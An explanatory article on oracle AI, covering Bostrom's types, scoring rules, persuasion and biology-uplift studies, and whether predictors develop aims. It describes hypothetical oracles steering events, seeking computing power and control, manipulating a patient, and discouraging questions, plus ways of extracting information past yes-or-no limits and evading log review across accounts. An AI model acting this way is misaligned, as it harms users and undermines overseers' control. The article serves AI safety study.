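# Oracle AI: the risks, testing and limits of systems that only answer questions

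## What is an oracle AI?

An oracle AI, or oracle, is an AI system designed to affect the world only by answering questions. What happens next depends on how people use the answers. Researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, have discussed the idea since at least 2005 as a way to use a very capable system without letting it act on its own. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions" and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

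An oracle AI is defined by how it connects to the world, so it can have any internal design and any level of capability. A pocket calculator is an oracle for arithmetic. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) uses the term "domain-specific oracle" for limited systems like this, such as those that perform mathematical computations. Most of the safety literature is about general systems that could answer questions on any subject better than human experts. The word also has an older, separate meaning in the theory of computation, where an oracle is an imaginary black box that instantly solves a given problem, even one that no computer could solve.

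### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the oracle as one of four types of advanced AI, which he called castes. Grace (2014) summarised his scheme for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 15*. The group's next discussion, *Superintelligence 16*, covered another of the types, the tool. The table lists the four types with present-day examples, most of them from participants in the two discussions.

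| Type | What the system does | Where a person decides | Modest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions and does nothing else | Before anyone acts on an answer | Pocket calculator, search engine |
| Genie | Carries out a high-level command, then waits for another | Before each command | Industrial robot |
| Sovereign | Acts autonomously, possibly on long-range objectives | Mostly before launch | Automated trading system |
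| Tool | Performs a function without a design for goal-directed behaviour | Usually at each use | Route planner |

Genies and sovereigns are agents. An agent here is a system that chooses its outputs for the results they will bring about. A tool is not built as an agent. On Bostrom's account, an oracle might be either a tool that produces answers or a rational agent whose only available action is to answer.

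The difference is easy to miss from outside. Suppose engineers ask whether a bridge will carry a heavier train. One oracle computes the load from the drawings and prints the result. Another considers each answer it could give, predicts what the engineers would do after reading it, and prints the answer that leads to the future it ranks highest. Both fit the definition of an oracle, and if the second ranks futures by how well-informed the engineers are, the two might give the same answers for years. People have long disagreed about whether a very capable system can remain a mere tool.

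The types overlap in other ways too. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, classes oracles as a subtype of genies, since answering a question is one kind of task. Bostrom held that each type could more or less emulate the others. The owner of an oracle can ask for a plan and carry it out, and the owner of a genie can order it to only answer questions. In his view, the types have much the same ultimate capabilities but represent different approaches to the problem of control. A builder who intends to restrict a genie heavily might do better to deny it access to the world and ask it for blueprints.

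Grace suggested two scales that underlie the scheme: how far a system acts on a set of preferences, and how far humans keep a continuing say in what it does. An oracle gives humans a large continuing say by design, but how far it acts on preferences depends on how it is built.

### Four systems against the definition

A weather model takes in measurements of pressure, temperature and wind and computes the chance of rain tomorrow. It does not choose between forecasts based on how people will respond to them. The model is a tool, and as long as it only supplies forecasts to people, it is also a narrow oracle. If a water company connects the model to a controller that opens a dam's gates whenever the forecast passes a threshold, the combined system acts before anyone has read the forecast, so it is no longer an oracle. The definition therefore applies to the whole system, including whatever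 receives the model's output.

A chess engine that suggests moves is harder to classify. It searches through possible continuations and picks the move that leads to the best position, so within the game it chooses outputs for their results, as an agent does. But the player decides whether to make the move. The engine is therefore an agent-like oracle, and it is harmless because it compares only board positions. Its search does not consider whether the player trusts it or will consult it again. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes building such narrow oracles for research. Each player would have one oracle that communicates with nobody else, and researchers could measure how much it helps players to receive longer messages or ask questions. They could also test whether a friendly oracle would suggest only moves whose value the player can understand.

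A chatbot without access to other software comes close to the definition, because its text reaches the world only through the person who reads it. Users also give it commands, but a letter it writes to a landlord, for example, has no effect until the user sends it. A chatbot that counts as an oracle by its connections to the world may still not give neutral answers, because of how it is trained. Developers first train the underlying language model to predict text, then commonly adjust it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses people rate highly. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, point out that this second step rewards outputs for their effect on evaluators' preferences. They cite sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they like to hear, as a present-day case of AI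 misalignment, meaning outputs that depart from what developers and users intend.

If the chatbot can run code, it stops being an oracle once that code can change anything outside the conversation. It could send a message or delete a file, and the user would learn of this only afterwards. In Bostrom's scheme, it is then a genie. Running code in an isolated workspace to compute an average and return the number still seems compatible with being an oracle. Every system must do some physical work to reach an answer, and an early sketch by Bostrom allowed an oracle to use specified circuits and consult specified sources. Web search is a borderline case, because it helps the system answer but every query also reaches someone else's server.

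### Origins and appeal

Bostrom was the first to suggest the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality. By December 2005, the idea was familiar enough for Michael Wilson, a contributor to the SL4 mailing list, to call building an oracle Bostrom's preferred option. In his reply, *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom (2005) wrote that "preferred" might be too strong because he had no settled opinion, and then explained what appealed to him about the idea.

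Bostrom thought it looked easier to specify the goal of answering questions under simple limits than the goal of a rival proposal. That proposal would have had a powerful AI remake the world in accordance with humanity's "extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. His example of a simpler goal was to produce the most accurate answer that the system could find within five seconds, using given circuits and sources of information, on a ten-page printout. People could then ask for drugs to cure cancer, or for advice on how to proceed with more ambitious AI. He also saw that those with the right to ask would be in a very powerful position, and that somebody would have to limit that right.

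Armstrong developed the same thought in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an undated companion to the 2012 paper. He argued that libertarians, communists, religious groups and environmentalists would each want an autonomous AI to have most of their own values before they called it safe, but would all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays confined and answers accurately. As a rough measure he used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Human values take much longer to describe than accuracy does, so by this measure a safe general AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe oracle. He added that readers need not take the argument too literally. One reason not to is that "accurate" has a short description when the question is whether a theorem has a proof, but not when the question is how a city should deal with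 its housing shortage. A useful reply to the second question has to leave most things out, and what to leave out depends on what matters to the reader.

Oracles are attractive partly because people can inspect an answer before they act on it. An agent may have already acted on its mistake before anyone notices, but if an oracle proposes a faulty drug, a chemist can examine the structure, test it on cells, ask a colleague and reject it. Early papers often add physical confinement, or "boxing", to help prevent the oracle from affecting the world except through its answers.

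Yudkowsky (2008), an early critic of the idea, objected in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a system needs goals even to decide how to think about a question, so limiting it to answering does not remove the problem of getting the goals right. He did not claim that an oracle was impossible to build. In a comment under the essay, he wrote that he reconsidered every year or so how much safety the concept would provide, because Bostrom thought it might be important.

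Inspection also takes time. Grace observed that work could become very slow if a person had to understand every decision, and that closely supervised systems might fail to compete with more autonomous ones. The same worry came up in the following week's discussion: if humans are slow and scarce compared with the machines, the machines' owners have reason to automate and remove humans from the process.

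### How close the systems of 2026 come

In line with this worry, companies now deploy the leading models largely as agents with access to tools. These agents write and run code, search the web and operate other programs over many steps, often with nobody reading the output in between. A plain chat window with the tools switched off is the closest most people will come to using an oracle, though the reservation about training described above still applies.

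A language model produces text whether it is part of an oracle or an agent, and the surrounding software determines whether a person reads that text or a computer executes it. One model can therefore be the core of an oracle in one product and of an agent in another. Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, whose central component would only estimate probabilities, but they state that their safety guarantees for this component do not rule out its use in an agentic system. This component could also become part of an agent through a short program that lists the available actions, gets the component's estimate of the probability that each one achieves some aim, and carries out the action with the highest probability.

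### Predictors and how to score them

An oracle is usually built around a predictor, a system that assigns probabilities to statements or outcomes. If a user asks whether a compound is toxic, the predictor returns a number such as 0.7. A predictor can make forecasts about agents without being an agent itself. In the proposal by Bengio and colleagues, which rests on this distinction, a system may forecast that a politician will lie, or even forecast the effects of its own published answers, without choosing its answers to bring about any outcome.

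What a predictor learns to do depends on its training objective, the quantity that the training procedure adjusts the system to improve. For the predictor in Scientist AI, the target is the answer that probability theory prescribes given the data. A prior is the probability that one holds before taking the data into account, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. Suppose that it rains on 30% of days in some town, and that the barometer falls before 80% of rainy days and before 20% of dry ones. The prior for rain is 0.3. On a day when the barometer has fallen, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

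P(rain | fall) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

If the barometer has not fallen, the same calculation gives about 0.10. A posterior can be wrong because of faults in the prior or the data. Bengio and colleagues therefore call a predictor "honest" even if it makes errors, as long as it is calibrated, fair and non-strategic, and no preference about an answer's effects influences the answer.

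A predictor is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% chance should happen. Calibration is useful but weak. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help residents tell which days will be rainy.

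A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, and some rules reward exaggeration. Suppose the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Someone who believes that rain has a 70% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, but they can expect 0.70 if they announce 100%. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs.

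The logarithmic score has this property. It is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so it is zero for a forecaster who was certain and right, and it falls without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. With a true belief *p* and a report *q*, the expected score is:

*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

For a true belief of 70%, different reports give these results:

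| Report | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.7 ln 0.9 + 0.3 ln 0.1 | −0.76 |
| 99% | 0.7 ln 0.99 + 0.3 ln 0.01 | −1.39 |

The forecaster who exaggerates to 90% gains a little on rainy days and loses far more on dry days. For any *p*, the expected score is highest at *q* = *p*, because its slope with respect to *q*, *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), is zero only there and the curve bends downwards on both sides.

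The logarithmic score also separates the two forecasters in the town with the barometer, although both are calibrated. Announcing 30% every day scores −0.61 on average, while announcing the posterior, 63% or 10% depending on the barometer, scores about −0.45. Developers use the same rule in the first stage of training a language model, when they score the probability that the model gave to each next piece of text. But the proof that honest forecasts get the best expected score assumes that *p* is fixed, so it holds only where the forecast does not affect the outcome.

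## How can correct answers do harm?

An oracle could cause harm even if every answer were accurate and no part of the system favoured one outcome over another. Answers are useful because people can act on them, but those people may be malicious, or their actions may have effects that neither the question nor the answer mentioned. A real predictor might acquire aims of its own, but the harms below do not depend on that.

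### Misuse

The simplest case is a user who wants to hurt people and asks how. "Which compound neutralises this poison?" and "Which poison has no antidote?" both have correct answers, and an oracle that only aims for accuracy has no reason to treat them differently.

Restricting an oracle to yes-or-no answers protects less than it seems to, because a user can still extract a file one bit at a time. Every computer file is a string of bits, and each answer carries up to one bit of information. The user first specifies a single file, for example "the shortest program that does the following, taking the first in alphabetical order if there are several". They then ask whether the first bit is a 1, and repeat the question for each bit that follows. A one-kilobyte file, enough for a short program or about 150 words of text, takes about 8,000 questions. A script that asks one question per second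 would finish in a little over two hours.

Many users would need far fewer questions. Someone with a list of a million candidate compounds can halve the list with each answer and find the most potent one in 20 questions, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Allowing "not sure" as a third answer raises the maximum information per answer from 1 bit to about 1.58 bits. Answers reach these maximums only if the user considers all the possible answers equally likely. A yes-or-no answer that the user could predict with 90% confidence carries about 0.47 bits on average.

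A cap on the number of questions limits how much information a user can get. With 100 yes-or-no questions, a user gets at most 100 bits, or less than 13 bytes. The owner can also read the logs, where thousands of questions about the bits of an unnamed program would stand out. But a user could spread the questions across several accounts, or break the project into technical questions that any student might ask. A low-bandwidth oracle goes further by restricting the subject of its answers as well as their length.

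### Do answers help people who lack skills?

A harmful project also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI helps people with very little laboratory experience. The researchers assigned 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to work out which materials they needed.

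The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the trial showed no benefit on this measure. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and a substantial benefit.

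The result is only weak evidence that AI help makes no difference. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models also frequently suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, so the trial did not test how much an accurate oracle could help a novice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result to estimate worst-case risk.

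Well-funded groups with trained staff face different obstacles. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A developer's assessment of its own product is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but this one does not contradict the trial. The model was about a year newer, and experts can recognise a wrong reagent and ask a better question, which Hong and colleagues suggest novices often cannot do.

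### Plans with side effects

Users with good intentions can also get a correct answer that harms them. Suppose the farmers in a valley ask for the plan that produces the largest harvest over the next ten years. The oracle compares four plans:

| Plan | Harvest over ten years (tonnes) | Groundwater left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present system | 100,000 | 90% |
| Install drip irrigation | 115,000 | 95% |
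| Switch to thirstier crops | 130,000 | 40% |
| Pump at full capacity | 150,000 | 5% |

The oracle recommends pumping at full capacity, which is the correct answer to the question. The score contains no term for groundwater, so a plan with a slightly larger harvest scores higher no matter how much groundwater it uses. A more powerful search can make matters worse, because it covers more plans, including ones that sacrifice other things the score leaves out. The farmers could add groundwater to the score, but they would also need to think of soil, debt, the villages downstream and whatever else the best-scoring plan might sacrifice.

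People could read an oracle's plan before carrying it out. Karnofsky (2012) based a proposal on this possibility when he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell did not recommend the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute assumed a powerful AI would have to be an agent. He pointed to Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings or ignore the suggestion, and the software isn't designed to trick anyone into accepting it.

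Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then executes the action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the alternatives that also scored well. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can replace the execution with a report. Karnofsky thought this was possible for most or all modern software and should be the default assumption about how general AI would work. A tool that needed more data would report what to collect and why, and people would decide whether to collect it.

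Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that "show the user a plan" sounds simple in English, but a programmer would need to specify how the system works out what the user wants, models the world, finds good plans without checking every possible one, and explains the result. Even if the system scores plans perfectly, it can examine only a fraction of them, so the plan it returns depends on the search method as well as on the user's wishes.

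Yudkowsky's most serious objection concerned the system's report to its users. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If an oracle recommends a DNA sequence whose protein supposedly cures cancer, people may have no way to check that the protein will fold as promised. The builders might therefore reward the system for plans that users understand, but this makes the user's state of mind part of what the system optimises. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain and near, because it predicts that the patient will respond by taking their own life, which ends the disease at no cost.

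The system in that example chooses its words for their effect on the patient, so the example does not quite refute Karnofsky's design, in which a second step reports the answer without maximising anything. Programmers can write such a step by hand for a route planner, because drivers need little more than a map and an arrival time. A plan with 10,000 steps has to be summarised, and Armstrong pointed out that the summary might leave out the one drawback people would care about. In current chatbots, a model trained on human ratings writes the summary, so the reporting step involves optimisation, unlike the one Karnofsky imagined.

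Karnofsky was right that a review step gives people a chance to catch errors, and that a system can have general ability without acting on its own. Chatbots could discuss almost any subject before companies gave them tools. One participant in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread about the proposal, took his main claim to be that tool AI would be safer because it allows more feedback, not that it would be easier to build. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't undermine that advantage for plans people can understand. But the advantage is much weaker for plans they have to take on trust, including many of the plans for which someone would want an oracle more capable than any human.

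### Advice that is right for each user

A person who checks an answer carefully can still miss harm that arises only when many people follow similar advice. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of navigation apps, which can make traffic worse by finding the best route for each driver separately, an effect known as Braess's paradox.

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from one town to another every morning, by either a northern or a southern route. Each route has one wide road that always takes 45 minutes and one narrow road that takes *T*/100 minutes when *T* drivers use it. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern one. The drivers split evenly, so everyone's journey takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

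An app now finds a side street that connects the two narrow roads and takes almost no time to drive along. Drivers can use it to take both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones, so the app recommends this route to all 4,000 drivers, and they all take it. The journey now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. The app's advice is still correct, since any single driver who went back to an old route would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. Yet everyone's journey takes 15 minutes longer than before, and no driver could have found the problem by checking their own route.

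### Persuasion

A selection of true statements can also mislead. Suppose ten facts bear on whether a policy will work. Five are favourable, and each should double a reader's odds that it will work. The other five are unfavourable, and each should halve those odds. A reader who starts at even odds and sees all ten facts ends at even odds. If the reader sees only the five favourable facts and takes them for a fair sample, the odds rise to 2⁵, or 32 to 1, which is about 97% confidence. An oracle without aims can produce such a list if the user asks only about benefits, or if a campaigner asks for the best case and passes the answer on to voters.

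Current AI systems are good at presenting a case. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. They did not know which they were talking to. The researchers instructed the models to persuade mainly by providing information, and measured every effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

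The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinion and by how much AI beat them, both in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 7 days' notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
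| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Two 4-hour sessions with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

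Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gave. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only matched the coached debaters, and it made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect well (*R*² = 0.89), better than the number of accurate claims did (*R*² = 0.75). Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with their feeling that their partner had made things up.

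Making an oracle accurate would not remove the source of the advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test an AI limited to true statements, so the size of its effect is unknown. But accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and on most political questions an oracle could find dozens of true facts that favour one side.

The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or with one of 18 professional fundraisers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

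The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers who spent about fifteen minutes talking to a stranger. A single conversation with an AI may therefore do little lasting damage to judgement. But many people consult chatbots every week, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

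### Pressure to remove the reader

In all these cases, a person has a chance to reject the answer. Gwern argues that competition will tend to remove that chance, because agents are worth more to their owners than tools are and can become more intelligent.

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law: the slowest part of a process limits how much one can gain by speeding up the rest. Suppose an analysis takes nine hours and a person needs another hour to review it. Dropping the review would save 10% of the time, which may not be worth the risk. If AI then makes the analysis 100 times faster, the whole process takes about 65 minutes, 60 of them for the review. Dropping the review would now make the process about twelve times faster, so the incentive to remove the human reviewer grows as AI speeds up the analysis.

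The person's contribution may shrink at the same time. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which humans play with the help of computers. At first the humans chose most of the moves, but later they selected from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. People who mostly approve suggestions also lose the skill to evaluate them, so requiring their approval can give an owner little protection.

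Gwern's argument about intelligence is that an agent can always choose just to answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting does not help. When acting does help, the agent should do better because it can decide which data to collect, how long to think about a problem and when to use other software. In medicine, for instance, researchers who examine results as they arrive can often end a trial with a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would require.

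Developments up to 2026, especially the companies' shift to agents, support the economic argument more clearly. Yudkowsky noted in 2012 that most software acts without asking permission. Cars adjust their own fuel mixture, for example, and trading programs place orders faster than any person could review them. AI used for persuasion may also come to act without asking. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. A campaign would lose much of the speed that makes AI attractive for this work if staff had to approve every message.

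The evidence on intelligence is mixed. Language models first acquired their broad abilities by predicting text people had already written, without taking actions or choosing their own data, which fits Karnofsky's expectations better than Gwern's. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason for longer, search for information and run code, all kinds of action that Gwern expected to improve performance.

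Neither argument shows that agents must replace tools everywhere. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the change. In the thread about Karnofsky's proposal, one participant compared agents to the atomic bomb and claimed that people always build what they can. Another replied that nobody appears to have built a cobalt bomb. The comparison is imperfect because there is far more demand for an agent that saves its owner an hour of review. Karnofsky had anticipated the worry about competition. He thought that anyone willing to launch an unsafe agent for quick gains would also ignore research on making agents safe, and that the appropriate response was security measures to stop people from launching one.

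## Could a system trained only to predict acquire aims of its own?

The farmers' oracle recommended draining the groundwater because the farmers had asked a careless question. An oracle with an aim of its own would be harder to guard against, because it could choose answers for the effects they would have, whatever people asked. According to a long-standing argument, aiming for accuracy would be enough to lead to this, even if the builders gave the oracle no harmful aim.

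### The argument from accuracy

The argument has three premises:

1. The oracle aims to make its answers accurate.
2. More computing power, more data or more control over events would make its answers more accurate.
3. Its answers can bring these things about, because people act on them.

The oracle therefore has a reason to give answers that bring it computing power, data or control. This is a case of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would find the same means useful. A reader commenting on *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a post by Rubi and Johannes, gives the example of a powerful optimiser that only has to settle whether one formula is true, but could gather knowledge and computing resources to get the best possible answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) mentions the extreme case of a system that would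 "turn the world into a supercomputer to use for making good predictions", but assumes that a pure predictor would never do this unless it was predicting an agent that would.

The premise about resources is true for most hard questions. More computing power and more measurements improve a weather forecast, though they don't help predict the toss of a fair coin. Controlling the outcome can improve predictions in both cases. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who could turn an event with a 70% chance into a certainty would raise the expected score from −0.61 to zero.

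Answers can also influence people, as the persuasion experiments showed, and they can gain the system resources without manipulating anyone. If a hospital asks its oracle how to improve forecasts of admissions, the correct answer may be to give the system access to the ambulance records. A predictor without aims would give that answer too, so a request for data is poor evidence of a hidden aim.

The argument is weaker on timing, because computing power that people supply in response to an answer usually arrives too late to improve that answer. It is therefore useful only to a system that cares about its later answers. A forecast, however, can change an event before anyone scores the forecast, so even an oracle that cares only about its current question could gain by steering the event it was asked about.

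### What training selects for

Most of the dispute is about whether a trained predictor aims for accuracy at all. A factory that throws away inaccurate thermometers ends up with accurate ones, but no thermometer tries to be accurate. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019), an Alignment Forum post, similarly argues that in machine learning the training algorithm searches for parameters that give accurate outputs, while the resulting model just computes outputs.

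The title refers to dualism, the view that mind and world are separate. A predictor may have learned that the world contains a device that makes good forecasts without having learned that it is that device. John_Maxwell contrasts such a predictor with a stock analyst who thinks a share is overpriced, realizes that saying so would lower the price, and looks for a column that will still be true after investors have read it. Checking a prediction against its own effects requires extra machinery that ordinary prediction doesn't need.

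In the comments, Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, argued that training favours simple models. A model that has learned how to make predictions, and has separately learned about a device that makes them in the same way, holds the same information twice. A simpler model would use one set of machinery for both and so identify the device with itself. John_Maxwell answered that a model does not automatically know how it works, just as people do not understand brains by having them. Even if Hubinger is right, the result is only a predictor that recognises itself, and it could still report its estimates without aiming to make them come true.

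Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought the answer depended on how developers train the system. If they use a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, predictions can't change the outcomes they are scored against, and he agreed that the model would probably not look for self-fulfilling predictions. If they let the system forecast the future, wait, and then train it on what happened, its predictions can influence the training data, so training favours models that make self-fulfilling predictions. Developers might not notice that they had changed anything important, since both methods seem to train a predictor on outcomes.

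A predictor that learns from its own effects can drift even if it has no aims and doesn't know it has any influence. Vanessa Kosoy gave a simple example in the same discussion. On each round, a predictor announces A or B. If it announces A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it announces B, B always happens. The predictor assumes that its announcements change nothing. It estimates how often each outcome occurs and picks its announcement at random in those proportions. If it starts by announcing each half the time, B happens on 50.5% of rounds, so it begins to announce B slightly more often, which makes B more common still. In the long run, it announces B every time, and an observer might conclude that it wants B.

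### Four ways to exploit influence

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, asks how a predictor could come to exploit its influence on outcomes if nobody intentionally trains it on the effects of its predictions. The paper lists four routes:

- The model searches over possible predictions and picks the one with the best expected score, either by design or because training produced a search.
- A selection pressure other than gradient descent acts on the model, such as economic competition. Gradient descent is the standard training method, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its error.
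- The model learns only from historical data, but developers then use it where it knows that it can influence outcomes.
- Developers build powerful models by a process that does not rely on gradients.

The last route is mainly a reminder that arguments about gradient descent may not apply to whatever replaces it.

A predictor that had learned to search would come closest to an oracle that literally aims for accuracy. Hudson takes this idea from a 2019 paper led by Evan Hubinger. Training favours any computation that gives good outputs, and on hard problems that may include generating and comparing options. Such a predictor would draft several forecasts, estimate each one's score, and output the one with the highest estimate.

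Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein give a reason to doubt that training would produce a predictor that searches for the forecast with the best expected score. To work out a forecast's expected score, a system must already have estimated the probability of the event. On historical data and under a proper scoring rule, that estimate is itself the forecast with the best expected score, so searching adds work without changing the forecast. If training favours simple models, it should favour one that reports the estimate directly. This argument is not conclusive, since a network may develop search for some other purpose and then apply it to its answers.

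There is experimental evidence for selection pressure, but only from very small systems. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a prediction task in which a learner can cheat. It forecasts two random numbers that average zero, so its best forecast for each is zero. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next round and becomes trivial to predict. That forecast adds at least 0.25 to the learner's squared error now but makes its task easier later.

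Ordinary gradient descent almost never led learners to give the distorted forecast. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, learners often gave the distorted forecast. The measure of error was the same and no learner planned ahead, but learners that happened to make their own later predictions easier were copied more often.

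Another test used a game in which each learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point but raises the next round's by a full point, so a learner that counts only the current round should defect (not cooperate). Yet Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even without a population of learners. Because it usually repeated its last move, most of its data came from cooperating after cooperating, which earned 0, or defecting after defecting, which earned −0.5. This made cooperation look like the better move for the current round.

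The researchers also ran 20 trials of a simulated news service. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also led to faster changes in readers' interests and in the mix of people who used the service. In this simulation, showing an article always increased interest in its topic, so the experiment tested whether learners exploit such an effect, not whether real readers respond that way. The extra change appeared only when accuracy was above 60%. To prevent it, Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This mostly worked in the two small tests but not in the news service.

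These results make it less important whether a predictor aims for accuracy, because selection can favour outputs that influence the future even if nothing inside the system has an aim. A company that released several versions of an oracle and kept the one with the best record would apply the same kind of selection pressure, though over far fewer rounds. Developers could try to avoid this pressure with consequence-invariant training, in which nothing rewards or selects a predictor for what its answers cause after release.

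### Caring only about the current question

It is harder to predict how a model that learned only from history will generalise. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle myopic if it considers each question in isolation and tries only to answer that one accurately. The table shows four policies a system could have learned. On historical data, all four give the system's honest estimate, so they get the same score.

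| Policy | Myopic? | What it may do once answers have effects |
|---|---|---|
| Report the estimated probability | Yes | Report the estimate as before |
| Maximise the expected score on this question | Yes | Steer the event in the question |
| Maximise total accuracy over all questions | No | Steer people towards asking many easy questions |
| Minimise total error over all questions | No | Discourage people from asking |

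An oracle that tries to maximize its total score could have a reason to discourage questions. Under a rule that only gives penalties, such as the logarithmic score, its total is highest if nobody ever asks it anything.

Past outcomes stay the same whatever the model outputs, so training on them cannot distinguish a policy that takes its influence on outcomes into account from one that ignores it. The training objective determines which answers score well on the training questions, but not what the system would do when different answers lead to different futures. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about language models, whose training data contain no case in which the model's own prediction influenced the outcome, and none in which it should have done so but did not.

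One commenter on Rubi and Johannes's post found it obvious that oracles would be myopic by default. An author replied that this was more likely than not, but that nothing in training pushes towards myopia and there was no way to guarantee or test for it. Another commenter warned that an oracle can easily lose its myopia later, for example if developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback.

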